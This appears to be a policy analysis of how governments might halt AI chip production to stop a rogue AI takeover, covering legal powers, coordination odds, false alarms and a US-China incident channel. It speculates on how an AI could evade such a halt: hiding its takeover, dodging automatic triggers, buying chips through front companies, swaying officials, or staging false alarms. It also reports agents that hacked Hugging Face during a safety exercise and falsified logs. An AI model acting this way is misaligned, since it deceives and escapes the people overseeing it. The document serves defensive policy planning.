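An invasion would be obvious to everyone, so McKinney and Harris could imagine an automatic trigger. The signs of an AI takeover might be less obvious, such as odd network traffic, a few large chip orders from an unknown company and a minister's change of position. An automatic trigger would need a sign that instruments could measure, and an AI might learn to avoid producing it. If ordinary accidents also produced that sign, the trigger could shut down the chip industry when no takeover was happening.

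China's leaders can also weigh a threat to destroy Taiwan's fabs and decide not to invade. An AI might be deterred in the same way. If its developers trained it on public documents, it would probably know about any published plan to cut off its chips. But an AI might be able to hide a takeover, which China could not do with an invasion. Since people would carry out the threat only if they noticed the takeover, the AI might respond by being more secretive.

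McKinney wants the loss of the fabs to be permanent, because a loss that China could soon reverse would do little to deter it. Permanent destruction makes more sense as a response to an invasion than to an AI takeover, because officials are much less likely to be wrong about whether an army has landed than about whether an AI is taking over.

Taiwan would have different interests too. During an invasion it might lose the fabs to China anyway, so it would give up less by destroying them. In an AI emergency it would be sacrificing its main industry to weaken an AI that most likely ran in American data centres. A Taiwanese president could reasonably ask the United States to switch off those data centres first, and would also worry, as Yadav and Reason do, that Americans would be less willing to defend an island whose fabs were idle.

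China is the one party that might be easier to persuade. It would never have supported a plan aimed at itself, but its leaders might fear an AI outside any government's control as much as American leaders would.

### Who could order a stop

Governments would mostly have to rely on laws written for wars, disasters and trade disputes.

| Government | What it controls | Possible legal route | What continues if it alone refuses |
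|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Nearly all AI chip fabs and most packaging | Emergency decree | Almost all production, until memory or parts run short |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory, Samsung's fabs | Emergency presidential order | Memory, and the fabs best placed to replace some of TSMC's output |
| Netherlands | EUV machines and their servicing | Export licences, emergency law on essential goods | Service and new machines for any fab still running |
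| Japan | Specialized chemicals and equipment | Export licences | Supplies for any fab still running |
| United States | Most chip designs, key tools, some fabs and memory | Export controls, possibly new legislation | Sales from stock and some production at home |
| China | Huawei and its suppliers | Direct orders to companies | About 6% of AI chips, by 2025 numbers |

Taiwan's constitution lets the president, with the cabinet's approval, issue an emergency decree to protect the country or its people from imminent danger. The president must submit it to the legislature within ten days, and it lapses if the legislature refuses to approve it. President Lee Teng-hui used this power after the 1999 earthquake. A decree to stop the fabs therefore looks legally possible, but the opposition has had a majority in the legislature since 2024 and could end it.

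South Korea's president can also issue emergency economic orders, which need the National Assembly's approval. South Koreans might be suspicious of a president who claims there is an emergency, because President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024. Within hours, the Assembly voted to end it, and he later lost his office. The Assembly's power to overrule the president protects against a false alarm or a dishonest president, but an AI with influence over enough legislators could use it to end a justified halt.

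The Dutch government can refuse export licences to ASML. In September 2025 it also used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to gain power over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. It had never told Nexperia to stop production, but the episode shows how quickly one government can intervene in a chip company and another can retaliate.

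Restricting supplies to a fab is less reliable than stopping the fab itself. In July 2019, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers used their stocks, looked for other suppliers and kept their fabs running.

American law has the widest reach abroad, because most advanced fabs use American equipment or software. In 2020 the United States used this reach to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, though it allowed about four months to finish existing orders. The ban was not fully effective. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying another Chinese company, Sophgo, after a chip matching one that Sophgo had ordered was found in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. An AI could exploit the same weakness by buying chips through a front company.

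The American government can also change its export rules quickly. In November 2026 it issued an interim rule that restricted Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips and increased scrutiny of exports to several countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. It would have more trouble closing factories at home. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even to keep them open during a war.

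Allies sometimes resist American pressure to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China* describes the MATCH Act, a bill from April 2026 that would stop ASML from selling some of its older lithography machines to China or servicing those already there. The Russian technology site CNews reports that Dutch officials were lobbying hard against the bill. The Dutch have a commercial interest in opposing it, since China provided 14% of ASML's sales in the second quarter of 2026. CNews also reports that the bill would give allies 150 days to match American rules before the United States acted alone. That would be far too long to wait in an AI emergency.

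### What one refusal would preserve

Taiwan's agreement matters far more than the others'. If Taiwan stopped its fabs and packaging plants, refusals by Japan and the Netherlands would preserve very little AI chip production at first, because the chemicals and machines they supply can't produce chips without working fabs. A South Korean refusal would matter more over time, since AI companies would take their designs to Samsung. Redesigning a chip for Samsung's fabs would take many months, so other governments would have some time to negotiate.

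If Taiwan refused, the fastest way to put pressure on it would be for South Korea to withhold memory chips. Micron would have to withhold its memory too, because otherwise it could sell everything it produced. ASML could also refuse to service machines, but that would work more slowly.

China is the most likely holdout, and probably the hardest to pressure. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that China can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines, but at high cost, and currently has no alternative to EUV for chips at 5 nanometres and below. China has also begun to make its own older, non-EUV machines. CNews cites plans for five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, too few to satisfy Chinese chipmakers.

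China's AI chip industry is small, but if production halted everywhere else, it would have the only new AI chips for sale. If Huawei kept producing at its 2025 share of current output and 9% of existing chips failed each year, its chips could replace up to about three-fifths of the failed chips by number. The share would be smaller by computing power, and an AI would have to obtain every chip Huawei made to reach it. A Chinese refusal to halt would therefore help an AI a lot if it only needed to survive, but would do little for one that needed to grow.

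Requiring everyone's consent makes failure likely. If six governments each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the probability that all of them would agree is

0.8^6 ≈ 26%.

In practice they would influence one another, so the probability could be considerably higher or lower. But allowing any one of them to act alone creates the opposite problem. Suppose that Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could each stop most production, and that each had a 5% chance of being fooled by the same false alarm. If they judged independently, the probability that at least one would order a halt is

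1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14%.

A reasonable compromise would let one government order a short stop but require several to extend it. The government that ordered the stop would still have to accept the cost and the blame if it was wrong.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency, RAND's two-hour exercise about rogue AI agents, four times with different people. The players first had to respond to an enormous cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computers worldwide, with no known motive.

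The players wanted very different, sometimes incompatible, responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Support for a supply halt would also depend on who was blamed. The United States would need China's help to close all the fabs if an AI had escaped, but it would hardly want to close its allies' fabs and leave China's open if China had launched the attack.

Many players thought the government lacked the means to deal with a rogue AI, and that by this stage an effective response might be almost impossible. They wanted a detailed plan for finding and shutting down affected systems to be ready before any crisis. They also saw that the government would depend on private companies, which employ most AI experts and own the networks where the evidence would be.

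The exercise was easier than a real emergency in one respect, because in the second round the organizers told the players who was responsible. Real officials might have to choose between conflicting theories. European governments have started to hold exercises too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions for senior officials in Germany, France and the Netherlands. Dutch consent would matter because ASML is based in the Netherlands. In the scenario used in these sessions, criminals were misusing a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, so there were human culprits to look for.

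A real attack in July 2026 took about as long to explain as the one in the RAND game. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

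Nine days passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI's finding, even though the victim had disclosed the attack publicly and OpenAI had its own records to search. A company that feared ruin might have searched less carefully, and a more capable AI might have hidden its actions better.

Finding a motive took longer. METR published its independent investigation on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercise was scoring them. That is alarming, but it is not an attempt to take over the world, so officials who had halted the chip supply on 20 July would have been reacting to a false alarm, with no good way of knowing it.

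A supply halt can usually wait for an investigation. At the recent growth rate, the stock of AI chips would grow by about 2% in nine days and about 12% in 46 days, the time until METR's report. Officials might have to decide within hours whether to isolate the suspected AI or cut the power to its data centre, but they could do either without interfering with the fabs. The main danger in waiting longer to stop chip supplies is that an AI could use the time to build up a hidden store of chips or influence the people making the decision. Briefly stopping suspicious deliveries would reduce the risk of a hidden store with little disruption.

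The strength of the evidence needed depends on how unlikely a takeover seemed beforehand:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is in a takeover.

If officials initially put the probability of a takeover at 1 in 1,000, they would need evidence about 100 times more likely in a takeover than otherwise to raise it to 9%, a level that might justify stopping AI chips. Raising it to 50% would take evidence about 1,000 times more likely. AI agents breaking into a company and falsifying logs would no longer be nearly enough, since that has now happened without a takeover. Evidence that an AI was secretly renting data centres and bribing chip officials would be much stronger, unless a rival government or another AI had planted it.

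### Undoing a false alarm

Governments might agree more readily to a halt that ended automatically. For example, an order could expire after two weeks unless several governments renewed it after seeing new evidence. Taiwan's rule on emergency decrees already provides a similar check.

If a shutdown order expired unless it was renewed, an AI that wanted the fabs back would only have to prevent a renewal, perhaps by persuading one government that the danger had passed. This would be harder if the order stayed in force until officials lifted it, but a false alarm might then keep the fabs shut for months, because nobody can prove that an AI is not hiding somewhere. It would probably be best to start with short orders and move to longer ones only if the evidence became stronger.

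Deciding in advance who would compensate chipmakers would also help. Chipmakers that expected to be paid would have less reason to fight the order and could keep their engineers on full pay, ready to restart. Without a promise of compensation, some engineers might leave before officials admitted their mistake.

After one expensive false alarm, governments would demand much better evidence before acting again. An AI that understood this might set off a false alarm or two before doing anything serious.

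### The line between Washington and Beijing

A halt could frighten China even if every chipmaking ally of the United States agreed to it. China depends on Taiwan's chips, and if they suddenly stopped arriving, its leaders might suspect an economic attack or preparations for war. A believable warning beforehand would make them much less likely to suspect this.

The US and Chinese governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which promise the channel and further talks in or by November. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders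 had agreed to use Trump's term. The difference is trivial, but in an emergency the two sides would need to describe the same event in the same way.

The channel was still unfinished in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two countries were still setting it up. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after a warning.

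Trump and Xi met again that month, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said this would not affect their competition for AI supremacy. The United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips four days earlier. After years of such restrictions, a Chinese official might well see an American request to halt chip production as another attempt to hold China back.

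Experts who spoke to VOA expect a modest system. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. One likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By these standards, the channel would carry warnings about events like the Hugging Face attack, but might never carry one about a slow takeover that did no damage.

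A warning would also have to be believable. The United States might need to show China how it had detected the AI, which could reveal intelligence methods or a company's secrets. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Regular exchanges about small incidents would let each side learn what a normal warning looks like, so they could more easily question a strange one.

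The channel connects the United States and China, the two countries with the most AI computing power, so it is useful for coordinating a shutdown of data centres. It leaves out Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which control most chip production, and China would almost certainly refuse to let Taiwan join as an equal. The United States would therefore have to pass the warning on to Taiwan, whose president would have to decide whether to close the island's most valuable industry based on American evidence.
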